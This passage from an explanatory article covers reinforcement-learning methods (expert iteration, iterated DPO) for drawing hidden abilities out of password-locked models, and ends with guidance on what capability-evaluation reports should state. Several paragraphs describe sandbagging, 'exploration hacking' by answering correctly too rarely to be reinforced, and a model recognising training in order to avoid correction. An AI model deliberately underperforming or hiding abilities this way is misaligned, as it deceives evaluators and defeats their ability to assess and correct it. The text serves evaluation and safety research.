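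The other main method uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. The model answers each problem twice, and the researchers keep the pairs in which one answer, y⁺, scored higher than the other, y⁻. Training lowers the quantity

**−log σ(β [log(p_θ(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺)) − log(p_θ(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻))])**

Here p_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p_ref is the probability it gave before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In *iterated DPO*, the researchers sampled new pairs for about 1,100 problems in each of 12 rounds and used the model from the start of each round as that round's reference.

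Expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the password score on code and code critiques, as long as the locked model's visible performance wasn't too poor. Neither method needed strong demonstrations, so an evaluator can use them to get better answers from a very capable model than any available demonstrator could write.

### Why it failed from a very weak start

The methods did worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. The table gives the expected number of correct solutions per round at different success rates, assuming all problems are equally hard.

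| Chance of a correct answer | Correct answers out of 640 | Share of the 64 chosen answers that are correct | Usable DPO pairs from 1,100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 10% | 22 |
| 3% | 19 | 30% | 64 |
| 10% | 64 | 100% | 198 |
| 20% | 128 | 100% | 352 |

At the locked model's rate of roughly 3%, about 45 of the 64 answers in the first round of expert iteration would be wrong, so the model would train mostly on its own mistakes. An evaluator could discard every wrong answer, but that would leave only about 19 examples per round. In an extreme case, the locked model produced random tokens without the password, and reinforcement learning failed as expected because it had nothing to reinforce.

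A few mediocre demonstrations helped a great deal. The researchers first fine-tuned locked models on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, which is also weak but a better demonstrator than Pythia-1B, and then used reinforcement learning. The models often reached high scores in fewer steps. The researchers recommend ending the fine-tuning earlier than one would if judging by the model's score. They don't explain why, but a model that has closely copied the demonstrator may produce fewer of its own better answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

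A weak demonstrator can still be useful at the start of training, even if training only on its demonstrations would hold the score down. The demonstrations only have to raise the model's success rate enough for it to begin learning from its own correct answers.

### What reinforcement learning needs

Grading 32,000 answers is easy when a program can run code against test cases. It would be impractical if each answer were a laboratory protocol that an expert had to read, and even more so if someone had to carry it out. An easier substitute for the real grader can also train a model toward wrong answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues rewarded code according to GPT-3.5's ratings, the models learned somewhat faster at first, but their real performance eventually declined because the highest-rated code wasn't always correct.

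Expert iteration strengthens whatever behavior the grader rewards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes using it to make a model sandbag more often, by training the model on its own sandbagged answers.

The model also has to succeed occasionally because, as Roger and Greenblatt point out, reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model has already produced. A model could therefore hide an ability by giving good answers so rarely that none turned up, a strategy called *exploration hacking*. If it answered correctly once in 100,000 attempts, 32,000 attempts would have a 27% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

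Such a model would have to be very consistent. In the experiments, reinforcement learning failed only when the starting performance was very poor, which Roger and Greenblatt take as evidence that models can't easily sandbag on many tasks with checkable answers. But their weak policies had first learned to imitate the strong policy, though poorly, so the locked models sometimes gave a good answer. A real model with a hidden ability might give fewer good answers for the training to reinforce.

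*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that a sandbagging model could recognise training from signs such as easily checked answers, perform well enough to avoid correction, and keep underperforming on other tasks. Demonstrations from another model might be another such sign, since they wouldn't read like the sandbagging model's own text.

Reinforcement learning removes the demonstrator's influence, but the model can still learn a new method through practice, by finding something that works and building on it. The grades themselves provide little information. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, so 32,000 grades carry at most 4,000 bytes, far less than the text of a few thousand expert solutions. Li and Liu argue that the choice between demonstrations and rewards therefore doesn't determine whether training elicits an ability or creates one. Good demonstrations can pass on behaviour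 the model would never have produced, while reward training that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more common.

An evaluator can test whether fine-tuning taught the model a new skill or brought out one it already had by checking whether the model ever solved the same problems in many attempts before fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning used demonstrations, the evaluator can also use Donoway and colleagues' measure of how much information the model absorbed.

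OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning when it tested gpt-oss in 2025, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* proposes the method for tasks where nobody can write perfect demonstrations but somebody can judge the results. Reinforcement learning takes longer than fine-tuning on demonstrations but is still practical for small models. Greenblatt and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics processor for each run, compared with about one hour for supervised fine-tuning.

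### What to report

A reader can't correct for the demonstrator without knowing how the evaluator chose and used it. A report of a fine-tuned score should state:

- **The demonstrator:** the person or model that wrote the demonstrations, and any filtering or rewording afterwards.
- **The demonstrator's own score:** its result on the same test, with the same tools, time limits and number of attempts as the model.
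- **The number of demonstrations:** also their total length and the topics they cover.
- **The stopping rule:** how the evaluator decided when to end training, how many checkpoints they compared, and whether they chose among them using the same questions as the final score.
- **The control result:** how much another model gained from the same demonstrations, and the evidence that it lacked the skill beforehand.
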